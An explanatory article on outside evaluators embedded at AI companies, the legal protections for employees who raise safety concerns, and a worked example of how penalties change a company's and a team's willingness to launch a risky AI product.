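
Earlier that month, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The following month, Anthropic announced that staff from METR would get "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI said it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

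| Measure | Binding? | What it offers an employee who objects | What happens if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Protection for reporting breaches | Fines up to 3% of turnover; limits on the model |
| EU code, Measure 8.3 | Only by choice | Independence, room for challenge, no retaliation | The company may have to show compliance with the Act another way |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Anonymous channel with replies; protection for some staff | Up to $1m per violation of its safety and reporting rules; employees can sue over retaliation |
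| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No special protection | Up to $1m, then up to $3m for later violations |
| White House accord | No | Possibly an outside auditor to talk to | Bad publicity |
| Embedded evaluators | No | An outsider with permission to hear concerns | Bad publicity, or the evaluators leave |

Embedded evaluators could give employees an outside expert they may talk to as part of their job, which the laws don't provide. An employee with a vague concern could ask an evaluator whether it makes sense before risking a formal complaint. But according to The Hans India, Wang worries that employees will now be too afraid to tell auditors what is really happening. If she is right, even evaluators who work inside the company may hear only what executives would have told them anyway.

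Evaluators' access to information matters as much as where they work. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, employees are to share information except in certain categories, including the design of its models, which Anthropic says has a high risk of leaking. The excluded information includes the kind of designs the three researchers were worried about, which make a model's reasoning harder to follow. A company could keep the design secret and let evaluators test how much of the model's reasoning they can still read. That would reveal a problem in a finished model, but probably too late to influence the choice of design.

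Evaluators who need a company's permission have a reason to stay on good terms with it, so a legal right of access would protect them better. Globes reports that a new White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to recommend what responsibility the federal government should take for AI. The voluntary promises could therefore still become duties.

### When a penalty stops at the company

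Suppose a new law doubled the company's loss from a failure of the security agent, from $1,500m to $3,000m, but the team's pay and careers stayed the same.

| | Loss of $1,500m | Loss of $3,000m |
|---|---|---|
| Company's expected result | −$60m | −$210m |
| Company's highest acceptable chance of failure | 6.25% | 3.2% |
| Team's expected result | $1.3m | $1.3m |
| Team's highest acceptable chance of failure | 28.6% | 28.6% |

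The law has widened the disagreement between the company and the team, because it has made the company much more cautious without giving the team any new reason to be. To make the team indifferent about the launch, managers would have to pass on $13m of the extra $1,500m, or less than 1%.

Executives can also respond by refusing more launches, without changing anyone's pay. If the security agent had a 5% chance of failure, the company would expect to gain $20m with the smaller loss and to lose $55m with the larger one, so executives who knew the odds would now refuse the launch. But if the team reported a 2% chance, the executives would expect to gain $38m even with the larger loss and would approve it. The penalty makes accurate information more valuable to the executives without giving the team any more reason to supply it.

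Existing fines are much smaller than the penalty in this example. A $1m fine would add less than 0.1% to a $1,500m loss. The largest EU fine, at 3% of revenue, could matter more. For a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13bn, it would be about $390m, which would lower the company's limit for the security agent from 6.25% to about 5%. A fine may also follow only some failures, and the company has to discount it for the chance that regulators never find out.

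Authorities could instead penalise the individuals who make the decision, as British regulators can when senior bank managers fail in their duties. This would affect executives directly, but it could also make them refuse good launches or hide bad news. It would affect the team only if the law held its leader liable too or the executives changed how they treated the team.

A larger penalty gives executives a stronger reason to protect people who object. If the loss is $3,000m, a warning with a 20% chance of stopping the security agent is worth $42m to the company, up from $12m. That warning would add only about $250, on average, to the value of the evaluator's own shares, so the company still has to make the warning safe to give.
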